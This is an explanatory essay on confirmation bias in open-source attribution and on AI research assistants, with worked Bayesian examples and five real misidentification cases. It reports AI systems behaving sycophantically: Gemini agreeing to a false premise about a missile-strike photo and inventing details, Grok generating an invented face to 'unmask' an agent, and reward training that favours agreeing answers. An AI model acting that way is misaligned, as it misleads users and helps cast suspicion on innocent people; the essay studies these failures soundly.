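# AI-Assisted Open-Source Investigation and Investigator Confirmation Bias

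## Open-source attribution, confirmation bias and AI research assistants

Open-source investigation (OSINT) establishes facts from material that anyone can lawfully get, such as social media posts, photographs, video, satellite images, company records and maps. Journalists, human rights researchers, police forces and security companies all use it. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, describes how, over a decade, these investigators turned public data into evidence of war crimes, environmental harm and human rights abuses, then also began to study bot networks, platform algorithms and generative AI. Much of this work ends in an attribution, a claim that a particular person, group or state is behind an act, an account or an image.

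Attributions go wrong for many reasons, including confirmation bias, in which people who hold a hypothesis tend to look for, and find, evidence that fits it. Investigators often have a suspect in mind before most of the evidence is in. Many now also use an AI assistant, a language model that searches, summarises, translates and drafts for them. Whether the assistant strengthens or weakens this bias needs to be tested, and the answer may differ from one step of an investigation to the next.

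### What an attribution claims

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, defines open-source information as anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes paid databases but not information obtained by writing to strangers and asking them questions.

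In an invented case, an anonymous account called Harbour Notes posts several times a day, in fluent English, against a small country's plan to buy air defences. A journalist there suspects that a larger neighbour's intelligence agency runs the account. She can read the posts, note their times, see which accounts repost them, and look up the registration record of the website that Harbour Notes links to. She can't see the login data, which only the platform holds.

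"The neighbour is behind it" could mean several things. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a joint study by NATO's strategic communications centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, distinguish attributions by how exactly they name the source:

- actors based in a certain country;
- individuals with ties to an organisation, such as a foreign military, where nobody can establish whether they acted on government policy;
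- an organisation acting on behalf of the country, which procurement contracts might show;
- particular individuals working for that organisation on the country's behalf.

The journalist suspects an organisation acting for a state. A website hosted in the neighbouring country's capital would show at most that somebody there is involved, but it is tempting to treat it as evidence that an organisation is acting for the state.

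State involvement also comes in degrees. Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-step scale from research on cyberattacks, which runs from governments that prohibit the activity, through those that encourage or coordinate it, to those whose own staff carry it out. To distinguish an operation that a state ordered from one it only coordinated, an analyst would probably need proprietary data proving direct command, which open-source investigators rarely have.

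The evidence falls into technical traces (domains, IP addresses, account data), behaviour (how the account posts, and in step with which others) and context (what it argues, when, and who benefits). For Harbour Notes, the journalist has plenty of contextual evidence, some behavioural evidence and almost no technical evidence. This is a weak position because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the behaviour and content of influence campaigns are often too generic to single out a source. They want analysts to attach a confidence grade to each attribution and to define the grade. The definition matters because a score of 70 out of 100 counts as "medium" in one of the schemes they compare and "high" in another.

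### Three forms of confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects. In an investigation, the bias can affect how a journalist looks for evidence, how she interprets it, and when she decides she has enough.

One-sided search is the most common of these. The journalist searches for the account's name together with the agency's. She checks the posts for phrases from the neighbour's state television but never for phrases from her own country's peace movement. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Guide To Conducting Effective Online Inquiries (Part One)* warns that a researcher who has already adopted a narrative picks search terms and platforms to suit it, and that the material she gathers then limits the conclusions she can draw. The tools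 add to the bias, since the same question can bring up very different results depending on the search engine and the wording. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite work by Leung and Urminsky on people who searched for "caffeine health risks" instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects" and did not notice that their queries were slanted.

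An investigator can interpret evidence in a biased way even when none of it is missing. Suppose Harbour Notes posts nothing on the neighbour's national holiday, and the journalist concludes that the office was closed. If it had posted that day, she might have concluded that the agency was hiding its involvement. An observation can't support a theory if the opposite observation would also have counted as support. Nickerson describes studies by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory it bore on.

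The remaining form is stopping early. After five matches, the journalist feels sure and begins to write without doing the check that might have led her to a different answer. Every investigation has to stop somewhere, so a short one is not necessarily biased. It is biased if the investigator applies a laxer standard when she likes the answer so far.

All of this can happen even if she does not want the agency to be guilty. Nickerson separates motivated forms of the bias, in which people defend a belief they wish to keep, from unmotivated forms, which appear even when people have no stake in the answer. A motivated attribution is one that the investigator's wishes shape beyond what the evidence supports. Both forms of the bias differ from deliberate advocacy, such as a prosecutor knowingly building a one-sided case, because confirmation bias is mostly unwitting.

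Plain error also differs from confirmation bias, which favours whichever suspect the investigator started with. If the journalist gets a time zone wrong, the mistake may point towards the agency or away from it, and over many cases such mistakes should favour neither direction consistently.

Over-trust in machines is harder to distinguish from confirmation bias. An investigator who over-trusts her assistant accepts an answer because the machine produced it. As long as the assistant's answers support the agency theory, nobody can tell which fault she has. When an answer contradicts the theory, an over-trusting investigator drops the theory, while one with confirmation bias disputes the answer or rewords the question until she gets a different one.

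### Wason's task and the defence of positive testing

Much of the experimental research on confirmation bias goes back to a study at University College London. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They could propose other sets of three, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed something narrower, such as "going up by twos", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that they fitted, and announced the guess.

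Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one and one announced nothing. Those who were right had tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for those who were wrong. The successful students also proposed 1.79 sets that conflicted with their own stated ideas for every set that agreed with them, compared with 0.24 among the others. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in more than half the cases.

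These figures are the classic illustration of stopping early, though they include only six successful students. Wason had also told everyone to find the rule with as few sets as possible, and that instruction may have hurried some of them.

The unsuccessful students checked a hypothesis by looking for what should be there if it were true, a method now called positive testing. Wason saw this as a failure to eliminate wrong ideas. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that positive testing is often a good method but fails on some tasks, including Wason's.

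Their argument depends on how two sets overlap. Let *T* be the set of things that have some property, and *H* the set of things the hypothesis says have it. A positive test checks whether something in *H* belongs to *T*, and a negative test checks whether something outside *H* does. The chance that a positive test will expose an error in the hypothesis is $z^+$, the share of *H* that lies outside *T*. For a negative test, the chance is $z^-$, the share of everything outside *H* that belongs to *T*.

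In Wason's task every set that goes up by twos also goes up, so *H* lies wholly inside *T* and $z^+$ is zero. A student could run positive tests for ever and never learn of the mistake. Wason designed it that way. If the hypothesis is too broad, so that *H* surrounds *T*, the situation reverses and only positive tests can reveal the error. Where the sets merely overlap, either kind of test can, and then their relative power depends on how common the property is. If *H* and *T* are about the same size, each making up a share *p* of the whole, then

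$$z^+ = \frac{1-p}{p}\; z^-$$

If one case in a hundred has a property, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative test to reveal an error in the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha think that most real hypotheses concern such minorities, like people with a disease or stars with planets, and that positive testing is therefore a sensible default.

The defence carries over to attribution only in part. If the journalist had a general profile of the agency's accounts, she would learn more per hour by checking accounts that match it, and finding a retired teacher behind one of them, than by checking accounts that don't. But this works only if she finds out who runs each account she checks. Wason's students had an experimenter who always gave the right answer, but nobody tells her who runs Harbour Notes, so she can only check whether it does what an agency account would do. A sincere local sympathiser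 of the neighbour would do most of the same things, such as repeating the same arguments, sharing the same articles and attacking the same ministers. Her positive tests would therefore succeed under either explanation, much as the students' tests of "going up by twos" did.

Klayman and Ha distinguish two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is examining cases that should lack the property if the hypothesis is true. The other, which is the one that matters, is running the test most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. For Harbour Notes, that test would be a check that should come out differently for an agency than for a sympathiser, such as whether the account was complaining about a local bus route years before anyone proposed air defences. Even that would not be conclusive, because an agency can buy an old account. It may also help to give the rival explanation its own name. Klayman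 and Ha report that people did much better at Wason's task when the experimenters labelled the sets outside the rule as a second category with its own rule to find, although participants still used positive tests for both.

### Weighing a clue

How much a clue is worth depends on how well it fits the rival explanations as well as the favoured one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In odds form it reads

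$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

where *H* now stands for the hypothesis and *E* for the new evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the last fraction. That fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

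Suppose Harbour Notes posts only during office hours in the neighbour's capital. If 80% of agency accounts do so, and 40% of otherwise similar accounts do too, the likelihood ratio is 2. A journalist who began with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, should move to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The clue makes agency control more likely, but by much less than the 80% figure suggests on its own. In the research that Nickerson reviews, people commonly ask how well the evidence fits their hypothesis and neglect how well it fits the alternative.

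Three more terms apply when investigators screen many accounts or faces. The base rate is the share of a population that has a property, here the share of comparable accounts that the agency runs. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property.

Each form of confirmation bias distorts the calculation in a different way. With slanted interpretation, the journalist gives a clue too high a likelihood ratio. With one-sided search, she multiplies only the ratios above 1 because she never looked for the others. If she stops early, she stops multiplying while the product still favours her hypothesis. Another error is to treat clues with a common cause as separate factors, such as ten articles that all copy one blog post.

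### What the assistants do

The simplest assistant is a chat window into which the investigator pastes material and questions. In The OSINTion's *AI Tools in OSINT*, a practitioner recommends using it to sort through leaks and forum archives too large to read, produce draft translations, spot similar phrasing across hundreds of documents, write up verified findings, and suggest where to look next. The practitioner also finds it useful to ask a model which usernames appear most often in a discussion, but warns that asking it to attribute those usernames to real people is likely to fail, often without any sign of failure.

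Other uses involve the evidence more directly. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photos. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested this claim for the investigative group Bellingcat and found big improvements, though people were still key to the work. In *Using AI In Investigations* (2026), a recorded Bellingcat talk, the journalist Craig Silverman explains how he prompted Anthropic's model Claude to act as a research assistant while he investigated a North Korean scam in which fake recruiters tried to get new hires to download malware.

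Search agents take over more of the investigation than other AI assistants do. A search agent chooses its own queries, opens documents and decides when to stop; "deep research" products are the commercial form. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. This lets it run a series of specialist tools that each used to require a trained analyst. Confirmation bias enters during the search, the first reading of the results and the decision to stop, all of which the agent now handles. If the journalist's suspicion influences her opening request, it may influence all three steps without her noticing.

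Researchers have measured little about how reliable AI assistants are in open-source investigation. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found many on collecting and analysing material but few on verifying and reporting it. Measured performance also depends on the choice of test. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91% against an average of 72% for human experts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) followed the workflow of real threat analysts and found that none of the models tested could characterise a complex attacker to a standard that analysts would accept. Attribution seems much closer to the second test, though newer models may well do better on it.

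Hallucination and sycophancy are separate failures of these assistants. Hallucination is the production of false content, such as an invented quotation, a web address that leads nowhere or a company that never existed. Palmieri and colleagues found more than twenty studies that name it as a concern, but only one OSINT system whose developers had measured it from end to end, with a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths distinguish it from hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, because it distorts a person's picture of the world through responses biased towards what that person already believes. A sycophantic answer can therefore consist entirely of true statements. If the journalist asks for signs that the agency runs Harbour Notes and gets eight real ones,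 she can check all eight against their sources and still not know what the assistant left out.

The two also occur together. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS tested Google's Gemini in late 2025 and published the results in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked about it neutrally. But when they wrote that they had read it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented details to match. This example involves one photo and one model, so it illustrates sycophancy in an investigation but doesn't show how common it is.

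### What would count as an answer

A documented misattribution can't show whether assistants make confirmation bias worse, because nobody knows what the same investigator would have concluded alone. Ideally, the same investigator would work on the same case with and without the assistant, but people can't forget a case they have already worked on. An experimenter could instead randomly assign similar investigators to the two conditions, or give each investigator closely matched cases, some with the assistant and some without. The experimenter has to know the correct answer to each case. The initial suspicion also has to be right in some cases and wrong in others, because if it were always wrong, an assistant that contradicted every investigator would appear to reduce confirmation bias.

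Studies should separately measure how often investigators reach the right answer, how confident they are, and how often they accuse somebody innocent. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish an investigator who answers "unknown" from one who names the wrong agency, though only the second has harmed anybody. Confidence matters because it determines what gets published, and it can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Batista and Griffiths had people do a version of Wason's task with chatbots under different instructions, and recorded discovery of the rule separately from confidence.

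Investigators' confirmation bias is the difference, in cases where the agency is innocent, between how often they accuse it when they began by suspecting it and how often they accuse it when they began with no suspect. An assistant amplifies the bias if this difference is larger with the assistant than without it, and reduces the bias if the difference is smaller. If the difference stays the same, the assistant has no effect on the bias, however much time it saves.

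The gap needs its own measurement because it can grow even when both groups make fewer false accusations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without an assistant 30% of the investigators who start out suspecting the agency wrongly accuse it, compared with 10% of those who start with no suspect. With the assistant, these rates fall to 25% and 2%, but the gap grows from 20 to 23 percentage points. The assistant would have made the investigators more careful overall but slightly more dependent on whom they suspected at the start.

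## Wrong attributions on record and where each went wrong

Real investigations show how innocent people come under suspicion and why the suspicion lasts, though they almost never allow a clean comparison between investigators with and without an AI assistant. In each of the five cases below, people connected the wrong person to an image of a fingerprint, a walk or a face. The Madrid and Florida cases relied on police databases that the public can't search, so they are not strictly open-source investigations. But investigators faced much the same central task of deciding whether an unknown person in one image is a known person in another.

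### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated it through Interpol. Eight days after the attack, the FBI wrongly attributed the print to a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, later interviewed about 70 people to find out why the FBI had made the mistake.

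Nobody had suspected the lawyer beforehand. A computer system called IAFIS searched millions of prints in FBI databases and returned 20 candidates, including his. An examiner then compared his print with the Madrid print side by side. The true source, an Algerian man, wasn't in the database, but the lawyer's print was unusually close. Ten points in the Madrid print where a ridge ends or splits were arranged in much the same way on both men's fingers. When the right print is missing, a system designed to find the most similar prints returns the most similar wrong ones, and a larger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes.

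The examiners then found more similarity than there was. After matching the ten points, they began to see others in the murky parts of the Madrid print because the lawyer's clear print had them. The Inspector General's office calls this circular reasoning. They counted at least 15 matching points, enough to meet the 12-point threshold used in several countries, including Spain. They also relied on minute details such as pores and the edges of ridges, counting those that agreed and discounting some that didn't. None of the details they used appeared in the Algerian's prints.

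The FBI examiners already had much of the evidence against the identification. The entire upper left part of the Madrid print did not match the lawyer's finger. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference ruled out an identification unless the examiner had a valid explanation. The examiners' explanation was that a different finger, possibly another person's, had touched the bag there. But the ridges continued across the gap and the pressure was even, both of which suggested a single touch. The examiners explained away several other differences too. Each explanation was plausible alone, but the identification needed all of them to be true. As a hypothetical example, five independent explanations that are each 70% likely to be right have only a 17% chance of all being right.

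On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", though they had not asked what the Spanish doubts were based on. The following week one of them flew to Madrid to explain the identification.

By then the examiners also knew more about the lawyer. FBI agents had watched him around the clock and learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, though they found nothing that tied him to the bombings. The examiners knew none of this when they made the match, so it can't explain the original error, but it may help explain why they stuck to it. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have rechecked the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless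 character from American washing-machine advertisements. The Inspector General's office concluded that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered most, but that the lawyer's background also played a part.

The FBI arrested the lawyer on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed that the print was his, and the same day the Spanish police reported that they had identified it as the Algerian's. The court released the lawyer the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

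The software here was IAFIS, a search system whose design predates language models by decades, and the FBI is unlikely to have found the lawyer without it. Some outside experts also blamed the examiners' excessive faith in the system, but the Inspector General's office was not persuaded. IAFIS had produced a list, and a person chose from it. The first examiner had also searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. That is good evidence that he didn't accept whatever the computer offered, but weaker evidence of how he would treat a list that happened to contain an exceptionally close print.

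### The January 6 pipe bombs

On the evening of 5 January 2021, someone in a grey hooded top left pipe bombs outside the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington. The bombs did not explode. Almost five years later, the FBI had footage of the person but had arrested no one. On 8 November 2025 the conservative outlet Blaze News published Baker and Hanneman's *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025), which named a woman who had defended the Capitol during the riot on 6 January 2021.

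Her supposed match to the bomber was in the way she walked. According to The Debrief's *How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis?*, the article cited a program that rated the match at 94% and an unnamed "veteran analyst" who put it closer to 98% after watching the video. The footage came from an anonymous source, and Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* (2025) notes that the outlet never published it. The outlet also didn't identify the software, according to Mashable's *What is gait analysis and how reliable is this forensics tool* (2025), so outsiders can't tell whether it used AI. There is no sign that anyone used a language model.

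In the Madrid case the software suggested the suspect, but here someone seems to have chosen her first, because the comparison required videos of her walking. The comparison looked for confirmation of an existing suspicion. The published accounts don't mention any comparison with other people of similar build, which would have shown how often strangers also score 94%.

It is less clear why the writers suspected her. The Independent's *Federal cop sues right-wing outlet the Blaze after they falsely accused her* (2026) reports on the defamation suit she filed in April 2026. She alleges that one of the writers, himself charged over the riot, "sought vindication" by accusing her, and that the articles implied she had planted the bombs as a diversion. If a court accepted these claims, this would be a clear case of motivated attribution, but for now they are only her account of the writers' motives.

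Reasons to doubt gait evidence were available before publication. The Debrief describes a May 2025 review in which researchers at the University of Seville examined nine studies. They found that measurements of joint angles, which software can calculate, work inconsistently outside the laboratory, where clothing, mood and camera position change the result. Trained observers did better, but one widely cited method for them achieved 79% repeatability and 73% reproducibility in tests that used computer-generated walkers instead of poorly lit security video. The American Bar Association had said in 2023 that gait can corroborate other evidence but can't identify a suspect.

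The article also claimed confirmation from "several intelligence sources", which may not have been independent. CBS News' *How an innocent woman's name was tied to the Jan. 6 pipe bombs* (2025) reports that a person affiliated with a media organisation had tipped off the office of the Director of National Intelligence, where staff then drafted a memo about her. The memo circulated among officials shortly before the article appeared with similar details. Her lawsuit identifies the tipster as one of the article's two writers. If the intelligence sources had read the memo, Blaze News was treating its own theory as independent confirmation. Nobody has established that this happened, but it is consistent with the order of events.

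Another apparent link to her collapsed within days. Law enforcement had connected a transit card to a person of interest in the case, and the card's owner lived next door to her. In The Daily Wire's *There’s A New Development To The Blaze’s Jan 6 Pipe Bomb Story*, the owner said that a friend, not his neighbour, had used the card.

A home video cleared her by showing her playing with her dogs while the bomber was placing the devices, and the FBI had ruled her out by late November. The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* (2026) recounts her allegation that two days before publication, FBI agents with guns drawn searched her home while a helicopter circled, then kept her on a polygraph for hours.

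The FBI arrested a man over the bombs on 4 December 2025. Blaze News retracted its article that day but said its sources stood by their accounts. The man reportedly confessed but has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers have used the retracted story in his defence. ABC News' *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026) puts his trial in February 2027. Blaze News has since gone back to judging how people move, and its *Brian Cole Jr.’s physical presence, posture, mannerisms are no match* (2026) argues from video that the defendant isn't the person in the footage. The woman's innocence doesn't depend on the verdict, because she has an alibi.

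The software made a suspicion look like a measurement, which probably helped the suspicion spread. It is impossible to know whether Blaze News would have published without the 94% figure.

### The Brown University student

Five weeks later, social media users were matching gaits without any software. On 13 December 2025, a gunman killed two students and injured nine other people at Brown University in Rhode Island. Police released a picture of the suspect, and on 15 December an account on X posted it beside a photo of a current Palestinian student at the university. The posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. In *Brown University shooting*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Cercone (2025) traces how the accusation grew. Some users claimed that the student's gait matched the gunman's, and others falsely stated that police had named him.

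No evidence connected him to the shooting. In a statement after the manhunt, Brown University (2025) attributed some of the online speculation to people's "ethnic origin, culture and religion", a direct description of motivated attribution.

The most popular clue was that university web pages mentioning the student had disappeared. Influencers with millions of followers took this as a sign of a cover-up. But a university might remove pages about a student whom strangers were threatening, whether he was guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio of this clue was close to 1. Brown described such removals as a normal safety measure. It is unclear when the pages came down, but if it was after the first posts, the accusations had led to the removals that were then cited as evidence. The rumour may also have prompted the police to check on the student. One commentator said a source had told him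 officers were looking into the student, and the student's lawyers did answer questions from the authorities about his whereabouts. People could then have mistaken a routine check on the rumour for evidence that it was true.

Counter-evidence was public by 16 December, when Rhode Island's attorney general said at a news conference that web pages come down for many reasons, and that if the name in circulation were relevant to the case, police would be looking for that person. The accusations continued, but two days later police identified the gunman as a 48-year-old former graduate student and said he was dead. The account that had posted the photos didn't apologise, and told the student it had only said he fitted the description.

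After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, some Reddit users wrongly accused another Brown student, who was missing at the time. In 2025, a Reddit post helped investigators find the gunman after someone forwarded it to a police tip line. The post probably helped because it reached people who could test it against evidence that the public didn't have.

AI played no known part in the accusation against the student. According to the news agency AFP, however, officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of the suspect's picture could lead to more misidentifications. Three weeks later, AI-enhanced images led to misidentification in another city.

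### The "unmasked" agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Within hours, users on X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask from a still of an eyewitness video. Grok produced a clear, realistic face. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes how the picture spread that evening together with a name.

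At least two men with that name came under attack. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, didn't work for the immigration service and said he had 20 inches of hair. The other published a newspaper in Minnesota. Anyone who looked up either man could have found reasons for doubt within minutes. News organisations, including the publisher's own paper, soon identified the real agent, who had a different name.

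No processing can recover the part of a face that a mask hides. An image generator asked to remove the mask can only invent a face that plausibly fits the visible parts. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at Berkeley, told Brumfiel that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so the result may look sharp but be useless for identifying anyone. The users also asked as if the real face could be recovered, and Grok went along with it. Explaining the problem would have been more useful than generating a realistic face.

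This is the only one of the five cases in which a chatbot clearly took part. Grok produced false evidence, but how far that evidence caused the misattribution is less clear. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, confirms that the pictures were AI fabrications, but nobody has traced where the name came from. Somebody may have found a man who resembled the invented face, or the name may have started as a separate rumour that the picture made more convincing. If it started as a rumour, the accusation could have happened without Grok, though it might have spread less widely.

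### Face recognition in Florida

In a Florida case, face recognition software identified a suspect directly. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (September 2026) reported that the Jacksonville sheriff's office had wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man in a child-sex sting. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained. Payne links this arrest and a string of others to faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. In *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, Webster-Bass (2026) adds that the deputy responsible is not on the local list of officers whose credibility is in doubt.

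An earlier arrest that also began with a search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office shows how a match can displace other evidence. A man had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach. Police there sent footage from the restaurant's security camera to other agencies. The sheriff's office ran it through a state-wide face-recognition system, which returned another man's name and photo. A lawyer for that man stresses in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) that this was only a "possible match", meaning a lead. According to Waagmeester's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (2026), the match dates from 2023 and the arrest came eight months later.

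A Florida man arrested after a facial recognition match told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. His alibi was the stronger evidence, because police could check it and, if it was true, the match had to be wrong. Instead, they used the match as their key evidence against the alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Police in Jacksonville also had a North Carolina man extradited over a car theft, and he spent nearly three months in jail before investigators decided that he hadn't committed it, Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports. He said that he too had been hundreds of miles away. Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida* mentions that one of the two men had work timesheets to support his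 alibi.

The McDonald's case involved face recognition, which is AI but not a language model. The system supplied the wrong suspect, much as IAFIS did in Madrid, and police probably would not otherwise have reached a man who lived so far away. But the decision to arrest him was theirs. His lawyers argue in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) and its predecessor that police relied on the system instead of investigating. That is a plaintiff's argument, but police had ample time to investigate in the eight months between the match and the arrest.

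### How the errors came to light

The corrections in Madrid, Washington, Providence and Minneapolis came from people other than the accusers: another country's police, the FBI, state and local investigators, and news organisations. They either had not already settled on the accused or had better evidence. The FBI's examiners had studied the Madrid print more closely than anyone, but the Spanish police identified whose it was.

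Some of the best evidence of innocence was also private, including a home video and a set of timesheets. An investigator or search agent that uses only public sources will miss this kind of evidence, however diligently it looks for counter-evidence, so somebody has to ask the suspect where she was.

No AI assistant corrected any of these five attributions. Open-source analysis did correct an important claim about the Minneapolis shooting, though that claim was about what happened rather than who did it. The US homeland security secretary had said that the woman was trying to run over agents with her car. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reports that investigators at Bellingcat and the *New York Times* analysed the videos and contradicted the official account. They worked from the same kind of eyewitness footage that others were feeding to Grok,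 but they examined what was visible in it.

The pipe-bomb story fits the pattern of an investigator who starts with a suspect and uses a machine to help. In Madrid and Florida, the suspect came from the machine, and people became attached to the suggestion afterwards. Confirmation bias can therefore begin with an assistant's first answer, even when the investigator had no suspect in mind before asking.

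### What cases cannot show

All five of these errors came to light, which makes them unusual, because false attributions that nobody exposes look like successes. The Madrid error surfaced because the Spanish police kept working on the print and found a man who matched it better. If they had found no match, the FBI would still have had three examiners and a court-appointed expert in agreement.

Open-source investigators often attribute anonymous posts to organisations such as intelligence agencies, and errors in these attributions are especially unlikely to be exposed. A wrongly accused person has a lawyer and perhaps an alibi, and sometimes someone else is arrested for the crime. If the journalist from the earlier example wrongly blames a foreign intelligence agency for Harbour Notes, few people will believe the agency's denial, and the local sympathiser who writes the posts may prefer to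 stay anonymous. Collections of known errors therefore over-represent violent crimes with identifiable culprits.

The recorded cases also lean towards errors that interested a reporter. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI that includes the Minneapolis images, generally gives an incident its own entry only if someone outside the database has already reported it. When an assistant steers an investigator away from a wrong suspect, there is usually no story to report. The benefits of these tools are therefore at least as likely to go unrecorded as the harms, and a count of failures can't establish which are larger. CBS News puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years at over a dozen. Calculating an error rate from this would require knowing how many searches police ran, how many arrests followed, and how many of the people arrested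 were innocent without anyone finding out.

It is also impossible to observe how the same case would have unfolded without the tool. The accusations at Brown suggest that a crowd can claim a gait match by eye, so the pipe-bomb story might have appeared without a program. But the Brown case involved different accusers and a different suspect, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Even an exhaustive inquiry by the Inspector General's office could not establish whether the second FBI examiner in the Madrid case was influenced by knowing that a colleague had already declared a match. He declined to be interviewed, and the rules hadn't required him to record his reasoning. The investigators instead compared him with the court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with a colleague and reached the same conclusion. But the court had appointed that expert to review the FBI's identification,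 so he also knew the FBI's answer. Separating the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the print itself would require showing the same print to many similar examiners and telling only half of them that a colleague had found a match.

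## Telling the assistant whom you suspect

Nobody could run that experiment on the FBI's examiners, but it is easy to run on a language model. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it the same documents hundreds of times, name a suspect in half of the prompts and compare the answers. Several teams have run similar experiments and found that merely mentioning a suspicion has a small effect on the answer, while telling the model to support it has a large effect.

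### Four ways to ask

Suppose the journalist pastes 200 posts by Harbour Notes into an assistant, along with the registration record of the website it links to. She could then write any of these:

- "Who is likely to run this account, and how sure can you be?"
- "I believe the neighbour's intelligence agency runs this account. Can you check?"
- "Confirm that the neighbour's intelligence agency runs this account."
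- "Write the case that the neighbour's intelligence agency runs this account."

The neutral wording names no suspect. With "I believe", the investigator reveals her suspicion but still asks the assistant to find out whether it is correct, and "no" is an acceptable answer. "Confirm" assumes the result, so the assistant has to contradict her if the evidence is poor. With "Write the case", she doesn't ask whether the claim is true, and an assistant could do the job well even if the evidence pointed the other way.

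When the assistant points to the agency, she therefore learns more from some wordings than from others. The answer is evidence, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio. The percentages below are invented and assume she began with a 10% probability that the agency was responsible.

| Request | Chance of pointing to the agency if it runs the account | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Her probability afterwards |
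|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| "I believe" | 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 24% |
| "Confirm" | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| "Write the case" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The last request would probably produce the most persuasive text, but she would learn nothing from the fact that the assistant could write it. She could still learn from individual facts in the text, though she would have to weigh each one herself.

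A question can also contain the suspicion as a premise. "Which unit of the agency runs Harbour Notes?" assumes that the agency is involved, even though it sounds like an open question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls it "premise endorsement" when a model builds on a flawed assumption without examining it. Grok responded this way when X users asked it to unmask the agent in Minneapolis.

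Another of their categories, "stance instability", covers a model that changes its answer because the user pushes back without offering better evidence. Even an assistant unaffected by pushback can produce the same result by chance, since its answers vary between attempts. If it wrongly blames the agency one time in five, and the journalist asks in up to five new conversations, stopping at the first yes, she has a 67% chance of getting one.

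### Where the agreement comes from

Much of the tendency comes from training on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

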